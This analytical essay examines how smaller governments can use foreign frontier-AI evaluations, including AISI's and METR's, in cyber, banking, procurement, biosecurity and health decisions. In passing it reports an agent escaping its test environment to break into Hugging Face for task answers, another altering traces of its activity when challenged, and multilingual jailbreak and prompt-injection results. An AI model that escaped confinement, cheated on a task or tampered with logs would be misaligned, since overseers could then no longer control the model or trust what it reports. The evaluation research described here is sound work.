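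A ministry that read only Anthropic's report might expect the risk to stay low with the next model, since the same company would be applying similar safeguards. If METR is right, the risk is low largely because of what the models cannot yet do, and it could rise with the next release. So although both documents call the risk low, an official who had read METR's would have reason to check again sooner.

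The reviewers also worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A ministry could not have learned this from the published report.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They assessed Anthropic's argument based solely on the internal report and did not retest the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers cannot rule out that Anthropic would have kept a harsher review private.

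METR had reached similar verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but disputed how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

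A second opinion adds most when it draws on separate evidence like this. Suppose the developer's test and an outside test are both as lenient as the one described above, and taking precautions means a loss of 10. After one clean result, the probability of danger is 0.13, so the ministry takes precautions. Two clean results from tests that err independently lower the probability to about 0.084, so the ministry can adopt the system. Using both tests cuts the ministry's expected loss from 10 to about 8.6, although neither test alone would reduce it. If the outside evaluator only repeats the developer's test and makes the same mistakes, the probability stays at 0.13.

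Evaluators can get better evidence if they have more access, but they may then be able to publish less of it. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. The first results came on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An accompanying paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),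 notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to describe which redactions mattered. A foreign official can therefore learn where important evidence was withheld, but still has to trust METR's judgment of what that evidence showed.

METR is a private body, but a government institute with its own access to models can also check a developer's claims about what they can do. Developers may be inclined to exaggerate these claims, because an impressive hacking model is alarming but also advertises the company that built it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the governor of the Bank of England warned of systemic cyber risk, while the security technologist Bruce Schneier cautioned that early claims might overstate the immediate threat. AISI's evaluation gave both sides firmer evidence to argue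 about. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record in *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* that the evaluation had brought "much needed rigorous realism to the frenzy".

Martin thought the results showed hacking ability improving even faster than people had believed, but he compared Mythos to a brilliant striker who had so far scored only against teams with no goalkeeper. This is one expert's opinion, and it does not show that anyone made a better decision because of the test. But people could not have judged from the developer's announcement alone how much of the alarm was justified.

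### When the argument holds

The argument for using an imperfect result holds only if the state knows how reliable the test is, is free to disregard the result, and faces a decision that the result could change.

A test's reliability is hard to establish because nobody has a set of models known to be catastrophically dangerous to try it on. But rough knowledge may be enough. In the original example, where the false positive rate is 0.1, a clean result justifies adoption as long as the test catches more than 60% of dangerous models, so the ministry does not need to know whether the true figure is 70% or 90%. If the figure is below 60% and the ministry trusts the test anyway, it will do worse than with no test.

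A state can no longer disregard a foreign result if its law treats a clean one as automatic approval. The ministry would then have to adopt every model that the lenient evaluator passed. With precautions costing 10, its expected loss would rise to 12.9, compared with 10 if it had never seen the test. The same could happen without such a law if ministers felt unable to restrict a model that a close ally had cleared.

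Whether a result can change a decision depends partly on the stakes. If adopting a dangerous model caused a loss of 200 instead of 100, the expected loss from adoption would still be 10.5 after a clean result on the balanced test, and the ministry would take precautions whatever the institute found. A test has to be better for a clean result to be useful when the danger is greater. A result is also worthless to a ministry that can't restrict the model, or that receives the result after the hospitals have committed themselves. After the Mythos evaluation, the British government wrote to businesses urging them to strengthen their defences, but much of its advice repeated earlier guidance. The test probably changed very little for a firm already following that guidance.

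## Which decisions in smaller states depend on frontier test results

A test result has value only if it could change a decision, so the question for each of a smaller state's decisions about AI is whether a different result would have changed what the government did. Sometimes the answer is no because officials acted before anyone had published a test. Sometimes the reasons the government gave can indicate the answer. The remaining cases need a judgement about what a sensible government would do.

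Frontier tests bear most directly on whether to release a model, which smaller states rarely decide. In 2026 Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview, and the US government then decided who could use the models that followed. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) reports that Anthropic extended its restricted programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations, including some in New Zealand, that a US export control order on 12 June led it to cut off foreigners' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Washington lifted the order on 1 July. New Zealand had no part in these decisions. A smaller state can block a model at home, but it mostly decides which models to use and how to defend itself against those that others release.

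| Decision | What a different test result would change |
|---|---|
| How much access to give an AI agent on government systems | The decision itself |
| Which software flaws banks should fix first | The decision itself |
| How to prepare for a biological emergency | The decision itself, if the result is serious enough |
| National cyber security advice | Urgency, unless models can beat well-defended networks |
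| Bank supervision in general | Urgency |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Urgency, unless AI can disguise dangerous sequences |
| Incident response | Planning beforehand, but little during an attack |
| Positions in international negotiations | Priorities, occasionally |
| What information staff may enter into a chatbot | Nothing |
| Bans on DeepSeek's products | Nothing |
| AI in schools | Very little |
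| Risk scoring in hospitals and welfare offices | Nothing |

### Australia's cyber security advice

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published its first guidance on the new models on 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI published its evaluation four days later, so the British test cannot have shaped the advice. ASD (2026) issued an update on 30 April that discussed AISI's findings at length and concluded that events had confirmed its original advice that organisations should install security updates promptly, expose fewer systems to the internet and prepare for incidents.

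The evaluation did improve ASD's explanation of the threat. ASD could tell readers that Mythos's advance over earlier models lay in linking individual tasks into a complete intrusion, and that it was not dramatically better at the tasks themselves. AISI had also found that the model kept improving as it used more computing, so ASD warned that attackers' abilities would increasingly depend on how much computing and time they had. In the same update, ASD urged organisations to use AI to find flaws in their own software, citing Mozilla's report that Mythos had found 271 of the vulnerabilities fixed in a single Firefox release.

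ASD drew one reassuring conclusion that the test did not support. It noted that the model often got stuck moving between office and industrial systems, and took this as further evidence that existing defences, properly used, still slow attackers. But AISI had warned against concluding much from that failure, and its simulated networks had no defenders. If AISI had tested the model against competent defenders and it had still succeeded, ASD would have needed to give different advice. So ASD's advice did not depend on anything AISI was likely to find in April, but it could depend on the results of a harder test.

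Singapore also acted without waiting for confirmation. The *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), from its Cyber Security Agency (CSA), came out on 15 April, two days after the British evaluation, but still described how much faster the models could "reportedly" find and exploit flaws. It advised organisations on how to strengthen their defences.

### New Zealand's three statements

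New Zealand's cyber security centre, the NCSC, first responded on 23 April with *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026). The paper cited Anthropic's own report on Mythos Preview but did not mention AISI, which had published ten days earlier. The NCSC suggested questions for senior leaders, such as whether their organisation could cope with installing updates more often, and listed standard measures for network defenders, including multi-factor authentication, separating networks and removing unused software.

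The guidance also contrasted Mythos with other frontier models, which could find vulnerabilities but for which "creating a working exploit is not an automated process". This contrast was soon out of date, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on the same day, and a week later AISI reported that that model had also completed the simulated attack on a corporate network. An official who followed AISI's results would have understood the threat better than a reader of the New Zealand guidance, but would have recommended the same measures, because they help against both models.

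The second document, NCSC's *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (4 June 2026), told government agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected". It told them instead to check that they complied with existing security standards, make a named executive accountable for the risk, and fix serious gaps. NCSC acknowledged that it had adapted the advisory from an Australian one. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* quotes the sentence about not needing access from the Australian version, which is mandatory for federal agencies there and tells them to put the basics in place before using AI for defence. New Zealand was therefore relying more on Australian policy than on foreign test results. British findings may have influenced the Australian text, but ASD was already recommending the same basics before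 AISI published its findings.

On 23 June, NCSC announced that it "is accessing frontier AI models", nineteen days after it told agencies that they did not need the most advanced models. It was working with the companies that provide the models, and with vendors that had been testing them, to understand the risks and advise New Zealand organisations. It also wanted to use the models for defence.

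The two statements are compatible. A ministry can install updates without knowing exactly what Mythos can do, while the agency that advises every ministry has more reason to find out. NCSC did not name the models it was using or report any test results. If the models included Fable 5 or Mythos 5, it would have lost access to them eleven days earlier under the American order. Officials can learn a good deal by using a model through its provider, but such use is much more limited than AISI's work with the filters off.

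If AISI had found in April that Mythos could barely attack anything, New Zealand's policy would have stayed the same. NCSC might have published its guidance later or with less emphasis, but agencies would still have needed to install updates. The policy would have changed if AISI had shown that Mythos could defeat well-run defences. The June advisory would then have been wrong to say that agencies could protect themselves without advanced models, and officials might have had to disconnect important systems or buy AI defences quickly.

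Even so, greater urgency may help a lot. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from Verizon showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the American cyber security agency had listed as critical in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Most organisations already have the right advice and do not follow it. If a hospital board pays for faster updates because of a credible British test, the test has been useful even if the guidance stays the same. But none of the Australian or New Zealand documents gives evidence that organisations did act faster, and a frightening announcement from Anthropic might have had the same effect.

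### What banks and their supervisors did

Financial authorities reacted to Mythos within weeks. Qiu and Pal (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Australia and New Zealand central banks monitoring Anthropic's Mythos release*, that the central banks of Australia and New Zealand were monitoring the model and talking to other regulators by 22 April. In its *Financial Stability Report May 2026* (2026), the Reserve Bank of New Zealand gave Mythos as an example of how AI could greatly increase cyber risk. It expected the firms it regulates to have adequate defences and pointed to guidance it had already issued.

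This was the usual pattern. Crisanto and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reviewed how authorities in eleven jurisdictions responded. They found that supervisors were applying existing rules with more urgency, and that no response amounted to a new regime for AI. South Africa's central bank wrote to the industry about continuous monitoring and the duties of boards. Hong Kong set up a task force to share intelligence about threats. Germany's supervisor made a larger change by creating a division for short, targeted inspections of banks' computer systems, but this would have been a reasonable way to handle fast-moving cyber risks whatever AISI had found.

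Australia's bank supervisor, APRA, made more specific use of the British test. Therese McCarthy Hockey, one of its members, told an industry audience in June that AISI had confirmed Mythos could link a series of minor vulnerabilities into a major breach. Banks usually fix the most serious flaws first and leave minor ones for later, but if an attacker can combine several minor flaws, those need attention sooner. The European Central Bank likewise asked banks to look for even minor vulnerabilities. If AISI had found that models could not link flaws, banks would have had no new reason to change the order of their fixes, so the result affected what banks should do as well as how fast.

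Anthropic had also described the ability that AISI reported. But McCarthy Hockey recalled that some people wondered whether the announcement was a hoax or just good publicity, and a test by a government body helped to address those doubts.

Her other main warning, which did not rest on any test, was that a bank relying on one foreign model faced a "sovereign access risk" because an overseas government could cut off access to it. The American export control order had demonstrated this two weeks earlier. She also told companies not to wait for access to frontier models before improving their defences. The Australian and New Zealand advisories had given government agencies similar advice.

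AISI's numbers had a larger role in *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a BIS bulletin on AI and financial stability. The bulletin reports that GPT-5.5 "performed even better" than Mythos on AISI's expert-level tasks, at 71.4% against 68.6%. All four difficulty levels together contain only 95 tasks, so the gap is fewer than three tasks and is weak evidence of which model is more dangerous.

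The bulletin also estimates that a complete attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models such as DeepSeek. It assumes that the attack takes about 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for each attempt. These figures are the cost of running a model, whether or not the attack works. Weaker models completed fewer steps of AISI's simulation, so a supervisor who read $50 as the price of a successful attack would overestimate the threat.

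Aldasoro and colleagues recommend that authorities share information across borders, coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and give defenders early access to frontier models. Their main economic argument is that a bank which finds a flaw in widely used software gets only part of the benefit of reporting it, so banks search too little. This argument holds whatever pass rate models achieve in tests. They also had evidence from outside the laboratory. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement, and the number of critical vulnerabilities reported worldwide rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 after 1 April 2026. Without AISI's results, the bulletin would have had a weaker opening, but its recommendations would probably have been the same. The exception is early access for defenders, which is worth arranging only if the newest models are better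 at finding flaws.

### Why governments restricted DeepSeek

Several governments have restricted the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot became popular in January 2025. These are the clearest cases of governments acting against a particular model, so they are useful for checking whether testing influences such decisions. The reasons below come from Fortune (2025) for the first four governments and from the Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB (2025), for the fifth.

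| Government | Restriction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | Nationwide block by the privacy regulator | Handling of users' data |
| Taiwan, February 2025 | Ban in government departments | Security risk |
| Australia, February 2025 | Ban on government systems | National security |
| South Korea, February 2025 | Block on government devices | Collection of users' data |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | Ban on state-owned devices | Data handling and Chinese law |

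None of them cited a test of what the model could do. Australia came closest to citing technical evidence, since its home affairs minister referred to an assessment by the intelligence services. The official direction cited "an unacceptable risk to the Australian Government’s technology estate", according to Silicon UK's *Australia Bans China’s DeepSeek On Government Devices*. The intelligence services may have tested the model in secret, but the direction's wording concerns the safety of government systems.

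The Czech case is the best documented. NÚKIB objected to weak protection of data in transit, to the kinds of data DeepSeek collected, and to Chinese laws that give the state access to that data. The Record reported that Czech analysts had found users' data on servers in Russia as well as China. The Star's *DeepSeek bans being issued in growing number of countries* (2025) also reported that the cabinet's decision followed the agency's warning about the Chinese state's access to data.

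The Czech rules also exempt DeepSeek's open-source models if officials run them locally, with no connection to the company's servers. A model can write malicious code just as well on a Czech computer as on one in China, so the exemption would have made no sense if the government had been worried about dangerous capabilities.

Technical evidence still mattered, but it concerned where data went, which a national cyber security agency can establish by examining an app and its network traffic. NÚKIB said it had combined its own findings with information from foreign partners. A frontier test could have changed the Czech decision only if it had revealed a problem in the model itself, such as hidden behaviour that sabotaged the user's code. Such a finding would have been a reason to remove the exemption.

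### Chatbots and agents in government

Most government decisions about chatbots concern everyday use. The Australian Government's *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* include one from October 2025 on using generative AI with information marked OFFICIAL, the label for routine government business. Such a rule depends on how sensitive the information is and where the provider stores it, neither of which changes when a model does better on a hacking test.

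The United Nations Development Programme worked with eleven countries and territories to study how governments adopt AI in practice. Its report, *Small States, Big Signals* (July 2026), concluded that many of the most consequential decisions about governing AI happen outside formal policy. Procurement officers make them when they buy a system, vendors make them in contracts and software updates, and civil servants make them when they use AI without clear guidance or anyone to approve it.

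UNDP reported in a September follow-up on Trinidad and Tobago that officials there saw procurement as a way to govern AI without waiting for legislation, because a government can question vendors and set conditions before it signs a contract. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* puts public procurement in low- and middle-income countries at about 13% of GDP, or $5.4 trillion a year. AI is a small share of that so far, but the sums could become large.

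UNDP's findings come from workshops and visits, so they describe participants' experiences and do not measure how many decisions are made where. They still give reason to doubt that foreign tests will guide small states. A procurement officer choosing between two document-search tools needs to know what each does with the ministry's files and who pays if it fails. The officer may not know which frontier model either tool contains, and the vendor can replace that model in an update.

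AI agents, which can act without approval at each step, are the main exception. If a ministry wants an agent to maintain its software, AISI's finding about GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks is directly relevant to how much access the agent should have. If the finding had gone the other way, the ministry could reasonably have allowed more. This decision ought to depend on frontier tests, but there is little sign yet that it does. The New Zealand and Australian documents discussed above do not tie an agent's permissions to test results.

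Crisanto and colleagues give banks similar advice. They describe an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 in which an agent got out of its closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to its task. They recommend that banks using autonomous AI record what each agent does, limit the systems it can reach, require human approval for important actions and have a reliable way to stop it. Unlike most of the advice that followed Mythos, these measures go beyond standard cyber security.

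### Schools, hospitals and welfare offices

A school considering a chatbot has to find out whether it helps pupils learn, what it does with their data and whether its answers suit their age. A New Zealand school may also ask how well the chatbot handles te reo Māori. Frontier tests don't directly cover any of this. The closest is AISI's work on jailbreaks, which gives teachers a reason not to rely on a chatbot's filters alone.

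Many of the automated systems that affect people most are not frontier models. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) argues that the new safety institutes miss the systems that governments already use to allocate welfare, health care and agricultural credit. The paper counts fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, though nobody knows how many are still in use.

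In one Latin American country, a model scored children's risk of harm using data on 3.9 million children. It predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families, because that was the outcome it could predict best, but the government presented the score as a measure of vulnerability. Children whose suffering the agency never learned of could therefore get low scores.

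The model's headline accuracy figure was 0.94, where 1 is perfect, but this measures how well it ranks children overall. At the threshold used for alerts, the system identified only 73% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. In a typical group of 1,000 children, about three enter the programme. The system flags the 50 with the highest scores, who would include about two of those three and 48 children who would not enter the programme. Some of those 48 might need help anyway, but a caseworker who had heard only the 0.94 figure would expect far more of the flagged children to enter the programme.

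The second case is Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient may deteriorate. Auditors examined 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were correct 67.9% of the time for men and 39.3% for women, and it was also more likely to miss danger in women of that age. The auditors needed patients' outcomes by age and sex to find this. No result from AISI or CAISI could have replaced those records, and a better score on a cyber test would not have made the hospital's decision safer.

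Galdon Clavell and Magaard have an interest in their conclusion, since they write for Eticas, which carries out such audits, and want funders to require more of them. Much of their evidence comes from their own work, and outsiders cannot check the child-welfare audit because the commissioning bodies never published it. Their evidence on welfare and health is detailed, but none of the audits they describe examines a credit system. They also overstate how narrow the safety institutes' work is, since the international network's 2025 exercise tested agents for fraud and data leaks in nine languages. But their main point does not depend on these details, because a test of a general-purpose model in London cannot show how a different system treats patients in Brazil.

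The division is becoming less clear as public services adopt language models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also assessed a platform that gives farming advice in Kenya and India. Its developers had checked the answers carefully but had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. A foreign test of the underlying model's resistance to such attacks would have been useful, but it would not have shown whether the advice suited the local soil or who was responsible if a farmer lost a crop. Small island states can face a harsher version of the same problem when a minister has to choose between a foreign cyclone-forecasting model that nobody in the country can inspect and no early-warning system. Checking the model's forecasts against past local storms would help the minister more than any frontier test.

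### Biosecurity rules and emergencies

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. A smaller state may have few such companies, but it can require its laboratories to buy only from suppliers that make these checks. There is a case for this rule whatever frontier tests show, because a trained biologist could misuse synthetic DNA without a model's help. The rule would be more urgent if tests showed that models give beginners substantial help.

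Screening software compares orders with known dangerous sequences. If testers showed that AI could redesign a toxin so that it still worked but the software didn't recognize it, governments would need to require better software. AISI's October study of biological AI tools is relevant to a different policy, restricting access to those tools, which is mainly up to the countries and laboratories that create them.

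During a cyber attack, responders need to know what the intruder has reached and how to remove them, and a test score is little help with either. Crisanto and colleagues describe how one person, using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker took more than 150 gigabytes of data relating to as many as 195 million people. This happened before Anthropic announced Mythos, and ordinary measures such as installing updates and changing passwords could have closed many of the gaps. A government that watched only for dangerous test results from the newest models would have missed this threat.

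Test results can help defenders plan for attacks. If models can complete in hours what used to take a skilled team days, an exercise that gives defenders a week to respond is unrealistic. In AISI's own incident in July, one of its agents altered traces of its earlier activity when someone challenged it, so response teams should keep copies of their logs where an intruder cannot edit them.

### Positions in international negotiations

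Smaller states have more influence over international agreements than over model releases, but they usually base their positions on broader interests rather than on test results. Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamian innovation minister, argued in September that small island states should be part of global AI initiatives from the outset. According to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026), he warned that access to technology means little without the capacity to use and sustain it. His argument did not depend on how frontier models performed in AISI's tests.

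Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) sets out two options for countries that do not build frontier models. They can align with the United States or China in the hope of getting access to the best models, or coordinate with each other. The London think tank prefers coordination, partly because an alliance does not guarantee that access in a crisis. It suggests using the existing network of testing institutes to share information about threats, although that network was not designed for political action.

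Test results matter more to this strategy than to the Bahamian one. If Mythos had been no better than older models, governments would have had less reason to bargain for access to it. Results could also affect whether a small state supports limits on a particular kind of AI. For example, strong evidence that models resist shutdown might persuade a government that had cared mainly about economic development to support such limits.

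### Rare but severe risks

Counting decisions can be misleading. A government can make thousands of routine purchases and only one decision about how to prepare for an engineered pandemic, and that decision may matter more than all the purchases combined.

A government would be making a mistake if it ignored frontier tests because they rarely affected its purchases. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions about AI in a year, and in 999 of them better local evidence would prevent one unit of harm each. In the remaining decision, a foreign warning has a 1% chance of preventing 200,000 units. On average the warning prevents 2,000 units, about twice as much as local evidence prevents in the other 999 combined. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies whenever the possible loss is large enough.

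The 1% covers several conditions, however. The tests must detect the danger, the warning must reach the government in time, and the government must be able to act on it. A state that cannot stop a model's release can still reduce the harm at home. New Zealand closed its borders in 2020, and with a few months' warning of a new biological threat it could stockpile protective equipment and expand disease surveillance. It has fewer options against a model that escapes human control abroad, beyond limiting AI agents on its own systems and supporting international measures.

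Smaller states may also have more to lose. McCarthy Hockey cited the International Monetary Fund's warning that attackers may target developing countries because their defences are weaker. But the right response in cyber security is mostly the same whatever the tests find, so a more precise pass rate is of little use to those countries. Early warning about biological weapons could be far more useful, though it may also be harder to get from the testing states.

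## How borrowed assurance produces false confidence

Borrowed assurance is confidence in a model that rests on someone else's test, which the user cannot check. Seeing the result of a free test cannot make a government worse off on average if it knows how reliable the test is, but a government that overestimates the test's reliability can end up worse off than if it had never seen the result.

### What it costs to overrate a test

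The health ministry in the earlier example relied on a foreign test that caught 80% of dangerous models. Suppose the test catches only 40% of the models that would be dangerous in the ministry's hospitals, but officials still believe it catches 80%. Out of 100 models, 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe. The test now flags 8 of the dangerous models and, as before, 8 of the safe ones. The ministry takes precautions with those 16, losing 10 units on each, and adopts the other 84. Twelve of the 84 are dangerous and cause 100 units of harm each. The total loss is 160 + 1,200 = 1,360 units, or 13.6 per model, while the ministry expected to lose 6.4 per model. With no test, it would have taken precautions with every model and lost 10 units on each.

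A formula gives the point at which the test stops being worth having. If the sensitivity is s, precautions after a warning add 10 × (0.2s + 0.08) = 2s + 0.8 to the expected loss, and dangerous models that the test misses add 100 × 0.2 × (1 − s) = 20 − 20s. Together:

loss = 20.8 − 18s

This equals 10 when s = 10.8 ÷ 18 = 0.6, which is where the 60% threshold mentioned earlier comes from.

| True sensitivity | Dangerous models missed, out of 20 | Chance of danger after a clean result | Expected loss |
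|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 5.3% | 6.4 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 14.3% | 13.6 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 18.2% | 17.2 |

Only the officials' average estimate of the test's sensitivity matters, because the loss falls linearly as sensitivity rises. If they think 0.8 and 0.4 are equally likely, the average is 0.6 and the test doesn't help them. Several small problems can lower sensitivity as much as one large one. If three separate problems each make the test miss a tenth of the dangers it would otherwise catch, a sensitivity of 0.8 falls to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.58.

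The ministry would be slow to discover the mistake from experience. At a sensitivity of 0.4, the test flags 16 of every 100 models instead of the 24 the ministry expected, and only a handful of frontier models are released in a year, too few for anyone to notice the difference.

An overrated test does harm when it persuades a cautious government to drop precautions it would otherwise have taken. But if precautions meant a loss of 25 units, the ministry would adopt the model even without a test and expect to lose 20. Following the weak test would reduce the expected loss to 16, so the test would still help, even though officials think it is twice as sensitive as it is.

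### Reading "nothing found" as "safe"

A clean result means the testers found no serious danger in the areas they examined, with the methods and time they had. It is easy to drop those conditions when summarising the result for a minister. Suppose a cyber test catches 80% of the models that are dangerous because they can hack, but half of all dangerous models are dangerous for some other reason. The test then catches only 40% of dangerous models. This puts the ministry back in the losing case above, even though the testers made no mistake.

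The testers themselves have warned against this reading. In 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science as "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", meaning that evaluators could not confidently say a system was safe. techUK (2024), a British trade association, had already said that the institute intended its tests as early warnings of potential harm, and that it would keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. This secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to estimate how much the tests miss.

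How much a clean result means also depends on how thoroughly the testers looked. The AI Security Institute described a pilot system that starts with light, automated tests that staff can run within a few days, and moves to expert probing only if those tests turn up something concerning or surprising. It acknowledged that the light tests have low accuracy and that it did not know how far they could replace expert probing. If the light tests miss a danger, the expert probing that might have found it never happens. Results also varied greatly between kinds of hacking, so a model that scored poorly on one kind was not necessarily poor at another.

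Clean results deserve more trust than warnings, according to an argument that Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) attribute to the researcher Luca Righetti in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. On this view, a model's failure on an easy test can rule out a danger, but its success cannot establish one. A model that cannot answer questions about biology, for example, is unlikely to help a beginner make a weapon, but a model that answers them well may still be unable to help with the practical work.

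Righetti's argument is sound if the test draws out everything the model can do. Evaluators try to do this by rewording prompts, giving the model extra training or software tools, and defeating its safeguards. In 2024, the AI Security Institute said it was a long way from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. Its methods have improved since, but its Mythos evaluation showed that a model's performance can still be rising when the testers stop. A model that fails under those conditions might have passed if testing had continued, so its failure isn't enough to support the argument.

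### When the tested system is not the deployed one

A hospital uses a model together with instructions, software tools, filters and access to records, and the foreign institute may have tested the same model with a different set of these. AISI often switches off the developer's filters, which makes the tested system more dangerous than the product, so the results overstate the risk. If a hospital connects the model to its prescribing software, the results understate the risk, because the model can then cause harm in ways the testers never examined.

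The AI Security Institute listed changes that should prompt a new test, including a web search tool, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) and fine-tuning for a specialist field. It also listed developments outside the developer's control, such as a new framework for running agents or a new way to bypass the safeguards. A test result can therefore become misleading even if the model has not changed.

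The testing network's first joint exercise shows how much the test setup can affect a model's score. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on public benchmarks. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the model first scored 89.9% on school mathematics problems in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's answers and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

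On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the British team at 73.3. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining the instructions. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability, the team that put in the least effort would have published the most reassuring result.

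The three institutes chose easy, well-known benchmarks to learn how to test together, so the scores are little help in judging how dangerous the model is. But they found Singapore's error only because other teams had run the same test. A ministry that had received only Singapore's result would have taken 89.9% as an accurate measure of the model.

### Languages in which safeguards fail

A model's hacking skill is much the same wherever its user lives, but its safeguards may depend on the language of the request. All three joint exercises examined how models perform in different languages.

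| Exercise | Models tested | Language test | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | One open model | General ability | 14 |
| February 2025 | Two open models | Refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks | 10 |
| July 2025 | One closed and one open model, acting as agents | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | 9 |

In the first exercise, the model was more capable in English than in any other language, and much more capable than in Swahili or Yoruba. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested safety. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and ran them on Mistral Large and Gemma 2. People who knew each language then judged whether the answers were safe and relevant.

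The average share of acceptable answers was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The gap was modest, and on privacy English did worse than other languages. The models were weaker at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The Korean team looked at 127 attacks that worked in only one language, 98 in Korean and 29 in English.

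Singapore found a similar pattern in a separate 2025 exercise covering ten Asia-Pacific languages. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), attackers broke through safeguards more often in regional languages than in English. Attackers can choose the language, so a weakness in Korean is also a problem for a country where few people speak it.

Models did much worse as agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which two agents each received 156 tasks in English and in translations into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were harmless requests that came with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or that left out information the agent needed to act safely. The larger model passed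 between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%.

English came out slightly ahead overall, though not for the smaller model. The clearest failure was in Telugu, a language spoken mainly in southern India. One task was to pose as a customer service worker for Safaricom, a Kenyan telephone company, and send a customer a fake link for changing their mobile money PIN. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. A ministry that had seen only the English result would have believed the safeguard worked.

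These figures are imprecise because the institutes ran each test once, and with 156 tasks a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. A low pass rate also partly reflects incompetence, since an agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or using its tools incorrectly. On the Telugu tasks about sensitive information, technical failures accounted for about 14% of the larger model's results, compared with 1.3% in English.

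The automated scoring also introduced errors. In the second exercise, the language model judging the answers disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then supplied the harmful information. In the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues used two judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

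The judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, but stricter in Mandarin. In one task, an agent had to pose as a salesperson and give a customer a payment code, which the reviewers considered fraudulent. Both agents did it in both English and Telugu. One judge correctly marked this as a failure in English but passed it in Telugu, so the score was better in Telugu even though the agent was equally unsafe in both languages.

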